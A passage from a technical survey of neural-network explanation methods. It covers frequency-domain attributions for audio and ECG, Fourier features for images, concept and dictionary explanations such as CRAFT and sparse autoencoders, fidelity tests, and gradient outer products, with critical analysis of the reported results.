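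Vielhaben and colleagues first tested this on artificial signals, where the label depended on which of four frequencies were present among many others. LRP put 94% of the positive relevance on the correct frequencies, compared with 51% for plain gradients. For a network trained with strong noise, LRP's share fell to 80%. The measure assumes that an accurate network uses only the four target frequencies. If the network trained with noise also responded slightly to other frequencies, LRP was right to put some of the remaining 20% there.

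The short-time version did worse. The share of relevance on the correct frequencies was 36% with windows a tenth of the signal's length and 80% with windows half its length. The tones lasted throughout the signal, so dividing it into windows blurred the frequencies without adding useful information about time.

The next experiments used AudioMNIST, a collection of recordings of 60 people saying the digits 0 to 9. For a network that identified the speaker's sex, the time map was fairly even over the loud part of the recording. The frequency map showed that the network used the pitch of the voice and its harmonics, which are multiples of that pitch. For men, the highest relevance was at 99 to 156 Hz, 276 to 307 Hz and 425 to 438 Hz.

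A second network, trained on the amplitudes of the frequencies, was more accurate (98% against 92%) but relied mostly on pitch. For women, it also used frequencies of 18 to 20 Hz, which Vielhaben and colleagues identify as noise. Someone choosing between the networks by accuracy alone would pick the second without knowing this.

Vielhaben and colleagues also planted a shortcut by adding pink noise, which is strongest at low frequencies, to the recordings of "zero" in the training data. The resulting network labelled recordings of any digit as "zero" 98% of the time when they contained this noise. Its relevance in the frequency map was concentrated below 50 Hz, where the noise was, while a normal network used the pitch and harmonics of the voice. They write that only the frequency view can expose such a shortcut. This is a little too strong, because the time map also changed, with relevance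 appearing in the silence before and after the word. A careful reader could have found that suspicious, but would not have known which sound was responsible.

The frequency view also revealed a possible shortcut that nobody had planted. A network classified single heartbeats into five categories with 95.3% accuracy. In the time view, it seemed to rely on the sharp spike of the beat, as a cardiologist might. In the frequency view, the highest score was at k = 0, the average of the recording, for 44.3% of the test samples. *Explanation Space* (2024) repeats this example to argue that reliance on an average is hard to catch in time but easy in frequency.

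The evidence for the heart shortcut is weaker than for the noise because it comes only from the maps. LRP scores depend on the zero point, and if the average is the largest coefficient, it can receive a large score even if it isn't what separates the categories. The average may also carry useful information, since the recordings were padded to a fixed length, so shorter beats have more padding. A direct test would be to shift each recording up or down and check whether the predicted label changes.

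### Does the same share of features make a fair test?

Vielhaben and colleagues extended the deletion and insertion tests to compare explanations in different domains. They set samples, frequencies or time-frequency features to zero in order of their scores, or started from silence and added them. They plotted the probability of the correct digit against the share of features changed. For a one-second recording, 100% means 8,000 samples, 4,000 frequencies or, by their count, 40,000 time-frequency features.

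Complexity in the table is the entropy of the scores, which is low when a few features hold most of the relevance. Lower is better for deletion and complexity, and higher is better for insertion.

| Method | Features | Insertion | Deletion | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | Time | 0.73 | 0.28 | 6.69 |
| LRP | Frequency | 0.66 | 0.28 | 6.00 |
| LRP | Time-frequency | 0.69 | 0.31 | 7.26 |
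| Integrated Gradients | Time | 0.34 | 0.35 | 7.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | Frequency | 0.60 | 0.32 | 6.97 |
| Integrated Gradients | Time-frequency | 0.67 | 0.31 | 8.52 |

The test is reasonable for comparing methods that score the same features, but not for choosing between domains. On insertion, for the same network, time is the best domain with LRP and the worst with Integrated Gradients. Deleting the same share of features removes equal amounts of data in time and frequency, since each frequency has two numbers, an amplitude and a phase. But the damage still differs, because zeroing one sample leaves a tiny gap in the sound, while zeroing one strong frequency changes the whole recording. Vielhaben and colleagues warn that deletions may create different artefacts in each domain, so they put more trust in the start of the curves.

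They conclude, mainly from complexity, that frequency is the most informative domain for this network. But the highest possible entropy is the logarithm of the number of features, which is 8.99 for 8,000 samples and 8.29 for 4,000 frequencies. If they counted each frequency once, as in the deletion test, this difference of 0.7 accounts for LRP's entire advantage in frequency. For Integrated Gradients, the time map would then be more concentrated than the frequency map, relative to each map's maximum. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* avoids this problem by defining complexity as a percentage of the maximum.

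### Random masks and learned masks

LRP needs access to the inside of the network. *FreqRISE* (Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues, 2024) adapts the random masks of *RISE* and needs only the network's outputs. It transforms a recording, sets a random half of the features to zero, transforms the rest back into sound and runs the network on it. After thousands of masks, each feature's score is the average output over the masks that kept it.

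FreqRISE can give a positive score to a frequency that the network ignores. Suppose a network outputs 1 whenever tone A is present and ignores tone B. A scores 1 because the network outputs 1 for every mask that keeps A. B scores 0.5 because half the masks that keep B also keep A. This helps to explain why FreqRISE maps look noisy and have high complexity.

On artificial signals like those of Vielhaben and colleagues, FreqRISE always ranked the correct frequencies highest. For a network trained with strong noise, LRP ranked only 63.8% of the correct frequencies highest, and Integrated Gradients only 52.4%. Brüsch and colleagues simplified the maps by keeping the top 0.3% of scores. This threshold suited the task unusually well because it leaves about four frequencies, which is also the number of possible targets.

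These are the deletion scores on AudioMNIST, where lower is better:

| Task and features | Integrated Gradients | LRP | RISE or FreqRISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit, time | 0.121 | 0.144 | 0.207 |
| Digit, frequency | 0.150 | 0.128 | 0.119 |
| Digit, time-frequency | 0.127 | 0.134 | 0.076 |
| Sex, time | 0.250 | 0.231 | 0.266 |
| Sex, frequency | 0.232 | 0.235 | 0.226 |
| Sex, time-frequency | 0.212 | 0.228 | 0.230 |

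The results make sense for speech because a digit is a sequence of sounds, so both time and frequency matter, whereas pitch alone is a strong clue to the speaker's sex. As controls, Brüsch and colleagues also deleted features at random and in order of amplitude, without using the network to choose them. FreqRISE beat both controls on digits, and on sex in the frequency domain. This is better evidence than a comparison between domains. The 0.076 needs some caution because FreqRISE used smooth, overlapping windows, while the other two methods had to use separate rectangular ones. The researchers acknowledge that no existing method can identify the "correct" domain and leave the choice to experts in the field.

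Setting single frequencies to zero can create sounds that were not in the recording. Removing the fastest wave from the click (4, 0, 0, 0) leaves (3, 1, −1, 1), so the silent samples are no longer silent. *FLEXtime* (Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues, 2024) shows the same effect in a recording of the word "one". Zeroing all frequencies outside 124 to 130 Hz caused oscillations over roughly the first third of the recording. An ordinary audio filter for the same band did not cause them.

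FLEXtime therefore uses filters to split a signal into between 32 and 256 frequency bands. It gives each band a mask value m between 0 and 1, adds up the masked bands and adjusts the values to minimise

error in reproducing the prediction + λ × max(average mask value − r, 0)

The second term penalises the mask only when it keeps more than a share r of the bands, where r is usually 5% or 10%. FreqMask is a version that masks single frequencies instead of bands. The table shows the average probability of the correct class when only the top 10% of frequencies are kept, so higher is better.

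| Task | Random | Integrated Gradients | FreqRISE | FreqMask | FLEXtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's sex | 0.606 | 0.970 | 0.970 | 0.795 | 0.968 |
| Spoken digit | 0.207 | 0.604 | 0.858 | 0.557 | 0.907 |
| Physical activity | 0.245 | 0.814 | 0.836 | 0.845 | 0.854 |
| Epileptic seizure | 0.819 | 0.937 | 0.933 | 0.861 | 0.928 |
| Irregular heartbeat | 0.811 | 0.715 | 0.862 | 0.888 | 0.868 |
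| Sleep stage | 0.289 | 0.714 | 0.638 | 0.619 | 0.746 |

FLEXtime was the most consistent method, but the seizure and heartbeat tasks are weak tests, because a random 10% of the frequencies already gave a probability above 0.8. Brüsch and colleagues also gave FLEXtime an advantage by choosing its settings to maximise this same measure on validation data. The test appears to zero individual frequencies, so it may create the artefacts that the filters were meant to avoid.

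For one stage of light sleep, FLEXtime's map highlighted a band around 13 Hz, which matches the 12 to 14 Hz bursts doctors use to recognise that stage. It did not highlight the 8 to 13 Hz waves typical of being awake, perhaps because the electrodes were mostly at the front of the head. Agreement with medical knowledge makes an explanation believable but doesn't test it. The researchers did test the explanation for a recording of "six" by giving the network only the high frequencies that FLEXtime had highlighted, and it still recognised the digit.

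Smoothing the sleep maps made them easier to read but slightly less faithful, and the probability of the correct stage fell from 0.746 to 0.724.

*Learnable Time-Frequency Masks* extends FLEXtime to features with a position in time. Its method, XACT, learns a mask over the coefficients of a short-time Fourier or wavelet transform. XACT optimises the mask to preserve the prediction while staying small and smooth, and can also penalise scores in nearly silent regions.

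The researchers tested XACT on artificial telephone signals. Each telephone key has two tones. They placed these tones in one of ten time windows, along with up to four decoy tones and noise. On average, 97.0% of XACT's two highest scores were on the correct tones, compared with 93.3% for FreqRISE and 83.6% for LRP.

No method was best overall on real recordings. For sleep stages with short-time Fourier features, FreqRISE scored 0.923 on insertion and XACT 0.717. But the average probability of the correct stage reached 0.95 as features were added in FreqRISE's order, while the network identifies only 80% of the stages correctly from the full recordings. FreqRISE had apparently selected the evidence for the correct answer and left out the evidence against it. This can raise the output above its value for the full signal, so a high insertion score doesn't necessarily mean that the explanation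 describes the original decision.

### Waves in photographs

In an image, each Fourier feature is a pattern of stripes across the whole picture, with its own spacing, direction, strength and phase. Liu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution for Diverse Modalities and Models*, rank these features with a method called Fast Fourier Correlation. It changes the image in a few steps of gradient descent to reduce the network's error, then compares each wave before and after:

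score = 2p − r

Here r is the wave's original amplitude, and p is its amplitude in the changed image, counting only the part in phase with the original.

On ImageNet photographs, the top 4% of Fourier features were enough to preserve a vision transformer's decision for 80% of images. ResNet-50, a more traditional network, needed 15%. With a different scoring formula, *Fourier Feature Attribution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) needed 8% for the transformer, while the top 10% of features preserved only 70% of ResNet-50's decisions.

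The small percentages may reflect the photographs more than the networks, because a few waves, mostly wide ones, hold most of a typical photograph's energy. The lowest 4% of frequencies give a small copy of the whole picture, as the coarsest wavelets do. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, that copy is about 45 by 45, and the lowest 15% give one of about 87 by 87.

The scoring formula also favors strong waves. If the gradient is zero and the image doesn't change, p equals r and the score is the amplitude. A wave that stays at an amplitude of 100 scores 100, while one that doubles from 10 to 20 scores only 30. Larger gradient steps give the network more influence on the score, and Liu and colleagues got better results with them.

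Both studies compare their rankings with one based on energy alone, but in other tests. The work on Fast Fourier Correlation reports these results on CIFAR-10. Each score is the network's confidence when the least important features go first, minus its confidence when the most important go first, added up over the test:

| Order of removal | ResNet-18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier features, Fast Fourier Correlation | 6.59 | 6.76 |
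| Fourier features, energy only | 6.34 | 6.26 |
| Fourier features, frequency only | 2.79 | 2.37 |
| Pixels, best method | 2.87 | 3.00 |

Around nine tenths of the improvement over pixels comes from removing strong waves first, which requires no knowledge of the network, and the rest comes from the gradients. Liu and colleagues report no comparison with the largest coefficients for the 4% and 15% figures, so those figures can't show how few features the networks rely on. The gap between the two networks is more informative because both received the same photographs. It suggests that the transformer is less affected by losing weak waves.

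In an experiment on misclassified photographs, removing at most a thousandth of the Fourier features, highest scores first, corrected 25% to 28% of the mistakes. Removing features by energy again did about as well, while random removal corrected 3%. In one photograph of a kite, which the transformer had labelled "bustard", the 15 removed features formed a yellowish background like those in many bustard photographs, which is a plausible explanation of the mistake.

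Liu and colleagues also argue that Fourier features make deletion tests more valid, because setting a pixel to zero adds a new pulse to the image, while setting a wave to zero removes the wave. But both operations subtract one basis pattern, multiplied by its coefficient, and leave the other coefficients unchanged. Removing a wave can also create something new, as the ripples left in the four-sample click show.

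A test of which frequencies are sufficient should also check for false alarms. *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023) kept only the 1% of frequencies that mattered most for each class. The network VGG16 still recognised 76% of the oxen, but it also labelled 35% of the other pictures "ox". Those frequencies could produce the label but weren't enough to identify the animal, which the researchers treat as a sign of a shortcut.

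Networks can depend on weaker waves. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) studies a classifier that identifies which AI system generated a picture. Removing the low frequencies, which carry most of the visible content, left its accuracy largely intact, but removing the high ones made it collapse. Ranking waves by energy would therefore put much of the evidence this classifier uses near the bottom.

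## Features taken from inside the network

All the features so far divide the input itself, into pixels, segments or waves. A network also computes features of its own. Each layer turns the image into a list of numbers, the layer's activations, and a researcher can score these numbers instead. The first step is to split the network at the chosen layer:

f(x) = h(g(x))

Here g is the part of the network up to that layer, a = g(x) is the list of activations, and h is the rest of the network. Since h takes a as its input, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients apply to h without change.

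Like SIFT descriptors, the activations of a late layer usually don't determine the exact image. But here the lost information doesn't affect the output, because the output depends on the image only through these activations. The full list of activations therefore has an error floor of zero, but it is hard to find out what the activations mean.

### Neurons that respond to several things

The simplest features are the single entries of a, the neurons. Suppose a layer has three of them. A dog's eye activates them in the pattern (1, 1, 0) and a car wheel in the pattern (0, 1, 1). A picture that contains both might give

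(2, 5, 3) = 2 × (1, 1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1, 1)

Let the score for "dog" be a₂ − a₃, which is 2 for this picture. Gradient times input gives the three neurons scores of 0, 5 and −3. If the features are the two patterns instead, the eye scores 2 and the wheel 0. Both sets of scores add up to 2, but only the second shows that the network used the eye. The 5 is hard to interpret because the second neuron responds to both eyes and wheels.

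Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A common explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that networks encode more patterns than they have neurons, so the patterns have to share neurons. Researchers can instead score directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons like the two patterns above. The directions can come from concepts that people have named, or a program can learn them from the activations.

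### Concepts that people have named

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, started from named concepts. They used 30,000 images in which people had outlined objects and their parts. For each of 660 concepts, such as "bed" or "cliff", they trained a linear classifier to detect the concept from the activations at one position in the image. The classifier's weights, centred and scaled to length one, form the concept's vector q.

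The last layer of the network is linear, so its score for a class is w·a, where w is the weight vector for that class. Interpretable Basis Decomposition writes w as a sum of concept vectors plus a residual r:

w = s₁q₁ + … + sₙqₙ + r

The program adds one concept at a time, always the one that shrinks the residual most. It keeps every coefficient s positive because "not a bed" is harder to understand than "bed". The same sum then splits the score of any image:

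w·a = s₁(q₁·a) + … + sₙ(qₙ·a) + r·a

Each term is an attribution. Because a is an average over positions, each term also has its own heatmap, so the explanation shows both what the evidence is and where it is.

Suppose the class is "bedroom", with w = (1, 2, 2), and the dictionary has two concepts, bed = (1, 0, 0) and lamp = (0, 1, 0). Then

w = 1 × bed + 2 × lamp + (0, 0, 2)

The residual has length 2, which is 67% of the length of w (3). How much this matters depends on the image. With activations (3, 3, 0), the bed contributes 3, the lamp 6 and the residual nothing. With activations (1, 1, 4), the bed contributes 1, the lamp 2 and the residual 8. A list of the top concepts would put the lamp first for both images, although it contributes only 2 of the 11 points in the second.

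For ResNet-50 trained to recognise scenes, the average residual was 65.9%, close to that of the invented bedroom. Zhou and colleagues conclude that most of the network's behaviour lies outside their 660 concepts. If their percentage compares lengths, as the example does, this conclusion is slightly too pessimistic, because only squared lengths add up, and by squared length the residual is about 43%. Either way, to see how much of one particular decision is missing, a user needs the term r·a rather than an average over weight vectors.

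A larger dictionary can shrink the residual, but it also changes the scores of the concepts already in it. If curtain = (0, 0.6, 0.8) is added to the bedroom example, the residual disappears, since w is now exactly 1 × bed + 0.5 × lamp + 2.5 × curtain. The lamp's coefficient falls from 2 to 0.5, even though the network hasn't changed. Zhou and colleagues also warn that even a very large dictionary might leave a residual, because a network may use visual features that have no natural name.

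An incomplete dictionary can also lead an explanation to credit the wrong concept. In one example, the network VGG16 correctly recognised a crosswalk, and the explanation credited the concept "airplane". Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network was right for the wrong reason. But a vector trained to detect aeroplanes might also respond to pale shapes on tarmac, and their dictionary contained only objects and parts, so the explanation could not credit a colour or material instead.

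People paid through Amazon Mechanical Turk evaluated the explanations by comparing two for the same decision and saying which seemed more reasonable. Each comparison of two methods on one network had 200 ratings from at least 40 people. For all four networks tested, raters on average preferred the named concepts to Grad-CAM, to a similar single heatmap called CAM, and to Network Dissection, which attaches names to single neurons.

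This measures how reasonable an explanation looks, so a list of sensible objects unrelated to the network could also win. In a second, more demanding experiment, raters saw explanations of the same type for two networks that had given an image the same label, and judged which network was more trustworthy. With named concepts, they picked ResNet-50 over three weaker networks and rated it about equal to a mirror-image copy of itself. They did better than with CAM, but about as well as with Grad-CAM or marginally better, so the names added little to this judgement.

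### Learning the patterns from activations

A learned dictionary needs no list of names. Non-negative matrix factorisation starts with a matrix A that has one row of activations for each image. It looks for two smaller matrices without negative entries such that

A ≈ UWᵀ

Each column of W is a pattern over the neurons, and each row of U gives the amounts of those patterns in one image. For the dog and the car, the columns of W are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), and the row of U is (2, 3). The program improves one matrix while holding the other fixed, then swaps them, and repeats this until the squared error stops falling. Because no entry in either matrix can be negative, patterns can only add to each other, which tends to produce separate parts. More than one pair of matrices may fit equally well, so the patterns can depend on where the search begins. The residual is what UWᵀ does not reproduce.

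A sparse autoencoder is a small network that copies the activations by way of a long list z of mostly zero values:

z = σ(Ea + c)

â = Dz + b

In the basic version, σ replaces negative values with zero. The matrices E and D and the constants b and c come from training, which minimises

|a − â|² + λ × (sum of the entries of z)

The first term rewards an accurate copy, and the second pushes most of z to zero. The columns of D are the dictionary, which usually has many more patterns than there are neurons. *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Šula, 2026) expands 768 activations into 49,152 features. A dictionary this large has room for patterns that share neurons, but it isn't strictly a basis, since many combinations of patterns can produce the same activations.

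### An astronaut labelled "shovel"

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard et al., 2023) used matrix factorisation to explain why ResNet-50 had labelled a picture of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". An ordinary heatmap showed which part of the picture mattered, but not why. CRAFT picked out two patterns, one typical of the dirt in pictures of shovels and the other typical of ski trousers, which people often wear to clear snow from a drive.

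To build the dictionary for a class, the program gathers the images that the network assigns to that class, rightly or wrongly. It cuts them into crops, records the activations for each crop and factorises the activations into patterns. A person then names each pattern by looking at the crops where it is strongest. If a pattern makes no sense, the program can factorise the activations of its top 10% of crops at an earlier layer. For a new image, the program keeps the dictionary W fixed and finds the non-negative amounts that best reproduce the activations. It then traces each amount back to the pixels to produce a map for each concept.

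The explanation of the shovel is plausible, but the method partly determined it in advance. The dictionary came from images that the network labels "shovel", so the program had to describe the astronaut's trousers with patterns from those images. Ski trousers may just have been the closest match in the dictionary. Covering the trousers and running the network again would test the explanation directly.

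CRAFT measures a concept's importance to a class with a total Sobol index. The program multiplies the amount of each concept by a random mask value m between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and records the output of h. The index for concept i is

Sᵢ = (average variance of the output when only mᵢ varies) / (variance when all the masks vary)

If the output is 3m₁ + m₂, the indices are 0.9 and 0.1. If it is m₁m₂, each index is 4/7, and they sum to more than 1 because both include the interaction. The indices therefore lack completeness. They also have no sign, so a concept that counts against "shovel" would rank as high as one that counts equally strongly for it.

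Fel and colleagues tested whether the explanations helped people predict the network's output on new images. The scores below are the accuracy of people who had the explanations divided by the accuracy of people who had none, so 1 means no benefit.

| Task | Best pixel method | CRAFT, concepts only | CRAFT, concepts and maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 1.34 | 1.38 | 1.53 |
| Types of leaf | 1.13 | 1.12 | 1.15 |
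| Kit fox or red fox | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

The concepts clearly helped on the husky task, which used a biased classifier. On the leaf task, they were hardly better than a plain gradient map. No method helped on the fox task, and people who saw concepts did worse than those who saw no explanation.

### Can people recognise the pattern?

A dictionary is useful to a reader only if its patterns are recognisable. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) compared how recognisable dictionary elements and neurons are in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*. The March 2026 version reports 16,835 responses from three online experiments with 481 participants, 392 of whom passed the attention and performance checks.

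In each trial, participants saw nine images that strongly activated one neuron or one dictionary element, and nine contrasting images. They had to decide which of two further images belonged with the strongly activating ones, so guessing would be correct half the time. The researchers tested 80 neurons from each network. To find a dictionary element to match each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated the neuron most, learned ten patterns from its layer's activations, and kept the pattern that was most often the strongest.

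In the first experiment, the contrasting images were those that activated the feature least. If the left panel was full of monkeys, a participant could answer correctly by choosing the picture without a monkey, and never notice the pattern on the right. In the other two experiments, the researchers therefore drew the contrasting images from the same or related categories as the images on the right.

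| Network | Contrasting images | Neurons | Dictionary elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Least activating | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Matched by category | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | Matched by category | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Dictionary elements did better every time, and controlling for categories did not reduce their advantage. Colin and colleagues looked through the trials and judged that the control had worked only partly, so some answers may still have come from recognising categories.

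The dictionary helped more in deeper layers. With matched images, accuracy on dictionary elements correlated with depth at 0.35 in ResNet-50 and 0.38 in VGG16. The correlations for neurons were 0.09 and 0.24, neither significant after correction for multiple tests.

The choice of features also changed which network looked easier to interpret. VGG16 scored slightly but not significantly higher than ResNet-50 when the features were neurons, while ResNet-50 scored 3.6 points higher when they were dictionary elements. VGG16 had also scored higher in an earlier automated study of neurons, by 89.27% to 87.40%.

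Colin and colleagues explain the reversal by how widely each network spreads its patterns over neurons. For a pattern d in a layer of p neurons, they compute

alignment = (√p − |d|₁/|d|₂) / (√p − 1)

where |d|₁ is the sum of the entries and |d|₂ is the length. A pattern that uses a single neuron scores 1, and one that uses all neurons equally scores 0. With four neurons, (1, 1, 0, 0) scores 0.59. The average was 0.40 for ResNet-50 and 0.45 for VGG16, so single neurons give a poorer picture of ResNet-50. The gap is statistically clear but small, and two networks are too few to establish that it caused the reversal.

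The comparison may also favour the dictionary somewhat, because each element was the most prominent of ten candidates, while the neurons were not selected this way. Colin and colleagues note that dictionaries learned from a whole layer's activity still need testing.

These experiments measure visual coherence, not fidelity. People might easily recognise a pattern of yellow trams even if the network's output hardly depended on it. The researchers did use gradient times input to check that the dictionary elements mattered to the output about as much as the neurons did. This makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't test whether a list of such elements accounts for a decision.

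They chose matrix factorisation over sparse autoencoders partly because autoencoders are sensitive to their training settings. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues gave another reason for caution in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (September 2026). They trained 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision network and image collection. A language model read captions of image patches that activated a feature, described what the patches had in common, and used the description to predict the feature's activity on other patches. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

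The autoencoders reproduced between 89% and 99% of the variation in the activations, but their average interpretability scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. One that reproduced 95% scored 0.02, while the one that reproduced 89% scored 0.42. Other popular measures of interpretability correlated only weakly with this score and with each other.

The captions may be partly to blame because they drop visual detail, as Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge. Their check against human judgement covered only two features, "branches" and "water", and the correlation of 0.62 between people's scores and the model's had a confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat accurate reconstruction as a sign that people will understand the features.

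### Working out the output from the explanation

Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, tested fidelity by asking whether the explanation is enough to work out what the network computed. An explanation gives the strength of each concept in the image and its importance to each class. The obvious way to combine them is to multiply and add:

estimated score for a class = Σ (importance of concept × strength of concept)

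Kumar and Ahuja compare these estimates with the network's real scores for every class. They convert both to probabilities, add up the absolute differences and halve the total, so 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible.

Earlier tests were easier to pass. Fel and colleagues set concepts to zero in order of importance and watched how the output changed, which has the same weaknesses as deleting pixels. Other researchers rebuilt the activations from the concepts and ran the rest of the network on them, which doesn't use the importance scores. When Kumar and Ahuja replaced the importance scores in a perfect explanation with random numbers, one test of this kind still gave perfect fidelity, while their own test gave an error of 0.862.

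They then tested seven methods on a ResNet-50 that classifies Caltech-101 photographs, using five concepts per class. The table shows four of the methods and an entirely random explanation. ICE is an earlier method based on matrix factorisation, and HU-MCD represents each concept by a group of directions instead of one.

| Explanation | Error in probabilities | Same top label as the network | Correlation of class rankings |
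|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% | 0.068 |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% | 0.093 |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% | 0.149 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% | 0.366 |
| Random | 0.883 | 1.3% | 0.00 |

CRAFT is barely better than random by the first measure, but its estimates give the same label as the network nine times out of ten. Scale may partly explain this, because Sobol indices are shares of variance and weren't designed as multipliers. For example, if a network's scores for two classes are 4 and 0, the first class has a probability of 0.98. Scores a tenth as large give the same label but lower that probability to 0.60, an error of 0.38.

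Scale can't explain the last column, because shrinking all the scores doesn't change their order. CRAFT ranks the classes almost at random apart from the top one. Kumar and Ahuja point out that it learns each class's patterns only from images of that class, so the patterns for "church" fit a picture of a shovel badly. This may not matter to someone who asks only why the network chose "shovel", but explaining why it chose "shovel" over "ski" requires both scores to be right.

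Tests that rebuild the activations use the network to combine the concepts, so they mainly measure the information the concepts drop. The linear test also measures the error from adding the concepts up. ICE's figures are consistent with this, since its concepts preserve the label but give poor probabilities when added up. The linear test is fairer for a reader, who can add up five numbers but can't do the computations of half a network.

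Kumar and Ahuja found that ICE, HU-MCD and a related method, MCD, owe some of their fidelity to a residual that is used in the calculation but not shown to users, because it has no interpretation. Learning more concepts did not reliably help, and some methods, including CRAFT, barely improved or got worse. All these results concern the final layer, where the network's computation is exactly a weighted sum. The linear test doesn't apply to earlier layers.

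### Using a dictionary to correct a patch map

Šula used sparse autoencoders in earlier layers to improve an existing saliency map for vision transformers. The map comes from TransMM, which scores each image patch by combining attention weights with gradients. For every patch, Šula multiplied the strength of each autoencoder feature by the gradient along that feature and added up the products. Šula then converted the total into a multiplier, between 0.1 and 10 at a typical setting, and applied it to the attention to that patch.

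On chest X-rays, endoscopy pictures and ordinary photographs, this improved all three measures of fidelity. The correlation between patches' scores and the effect of replacing them rose by between 9.7% and 43.0%, but the area under the deletion curve improved by only 1.8% to 10.8%. Šula chose the layers and the strength of the correction using the same three measures, though on separate images, which gives the new method some advantage over an untuned TransMM.

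The supplement to *Faithful Attribution in Vision Transformers via Feature-Gradient Gating* (2026), the workshop version of the thesis, includes a derivation that limits how much credit the dictionary can take. If g is the gradient for a patch and â the autoencoder's copy of its activations a, the sum over all features is

Σ (strength of feature × gradient along feature) = g·â = g·a − g·(a − â)

The total for a patch is therefore gradient times activation, minus the share of the residual, which is the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Splitting the activations into 49,152 features and adding them up again changes a patch's score only by that share, because everything else cancels in the way that keeps a total the same in every basis.

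A small residual can account for much of the score. For example, if the activations are (10, 1), the copy is (10, 0) and the gradient is (0.1, 1), the copy keeps 99% of the squared length, but the score falls from 2 to 1. Dropping the residual could improve the map if it is mostly noise, but if the network relies on it, the map loses half of the evidence.

The finished map sums the features into a single score per patch, so it doesn't show what each one responds to. The supplement describes one feature that responds to text and watermarks and often lowers the weight of patches with date stamps or logos. Another responds to dogs' faces in general, which helps little in telling breeds apart. Others respond to edges or changes of colour and have no clear name.

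The usual way of naming such features is also risky. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* warns that attention mixes information from the whole image, so the patch where a feature is most active may not be the one that caused the activity. It proposes treating the feature's activity as an output and computing a saliency map for it. On the CLIP vision transformer, these saliency maps often differed from maps of the activity itself.

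A more demanding use of a dictionary is to replace the network's own computations with interpretable features. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) did this for vision transformers in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, where they studied 6,600 autoencoder features from all layers. They report that the resulting model is much simpler than the original and still faithful to it. This is evidence that autoencoder features can faithfully explain more than the last layer, although a circuit through many layers is harder to read than a list of five concepts.

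### Abstraction or measured error

Researchers disagree about whether fidelity should be the goal. Boggust, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Faithfulness*, call it "not a productive goal" for saliency methods. A complete and accurate account of a network would resemble a printout of its weights, which nobody could use. They regard a saliency map as an abstraction, like test accuracy, that leaves out some information so that people can understand it.

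They propose nine properties that users can weigh against each other, rather than a single standard. One is determinism. Two runs of LIME on the same photograph of a skin lesion can highlight different areas, and a doctor who sees only one run could be misled. Another is sensitivity to the model. Guided backpropagation responds to changes in the image but not in the network, so it is useless for comparing networks, though it may be acceptable for comparing images.

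Kumar and Ahuja also accept that every explanation loses something, but they want the loss measured and reported next to any claim about readability. They argue that inadequate tests had misled researchers into believing that current methods were faithful, whereas the linear test showed significant errors in all seven methods.

The case for measurement seems stronger. Boggust and colleagues show that zero error is the wrong target, but they don't show that the size of the error is unimportant. Their comparison with test accuracy suggests that it matters, since accuracy leaves out a great deal but other people can still check it. Some of their nine properties, such as sensitivity to the model, are also aspects of fidelity. They partly acknowledge this when they describe the framework as breaking faithfulness into smaller units.

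They are right, however, that one number isn't enough to choose a method. The errors in the table depend on the assumption that a reader multiplies and adds, which suits some methods better than others, so any report of an error needs to include the rule that produced it.

Interpretable Basis Decomposition shows that an explanation can be short and still show how much it leaves out. The explanation can list a few named concepts and then give r·a, the part of the score that none of the method's concepts covers. For the second bedroom, one extra line would show that this part was 8 of the 11 points.

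## Directions computed from the model's own gradients

The features so far came from a person, from the data, or from a dictionary trained to reconstruct a network's activations. A network could therefore respond to something that none of them captured. Another approach computes the features from the model's gradients, by finding the combined changes to the input that change the output most.

### Averaging slopes without cancelling them

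The gradient at one input points in the direction in which the output rises fastest, but it describes the model only near that input. Averaging gradients over many inputs can fail because opposite gradients cancel. For example, the model (x₁ − x₂)² responds to an edge of either sign. Its gradient is (2, −2) at (3, 2) and (−2, 2) at (2, 3), so the average is zero.

The average gradient outer product (AGOP) avoids this. For each input in a reference set, the program multiplies every pair of slopes, puts the products in a square matrix and averages the matrices:

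M = (1/n) Σ ggᵀ

Here g is the gradient at one of the n inputs. At both (3, 2) and (2, 3), the matrix has rows (4, −4) and (−4, 4), so the two matrices do not cancel when averaged. For any direction v of length one, vᵀMv is the average squared slope of the output along v. The leading eigenvector of M is the direction in which this average is largest, and its eigenvalue is that largest average.

The edge detector f = x₁ − x₂ has the gradient (1, −1) everywhere, so M has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Its eigenvalues are 2 and 0. The leading direction is (1, −1), which raises one pixel and lowers the other. The direction with eigenvalue 0 is (1, 1), which brightens both pixels and doesn't change the output. These are the difference and sum patterns from the two-pixel example, but this time they are computed from the model's gradient.

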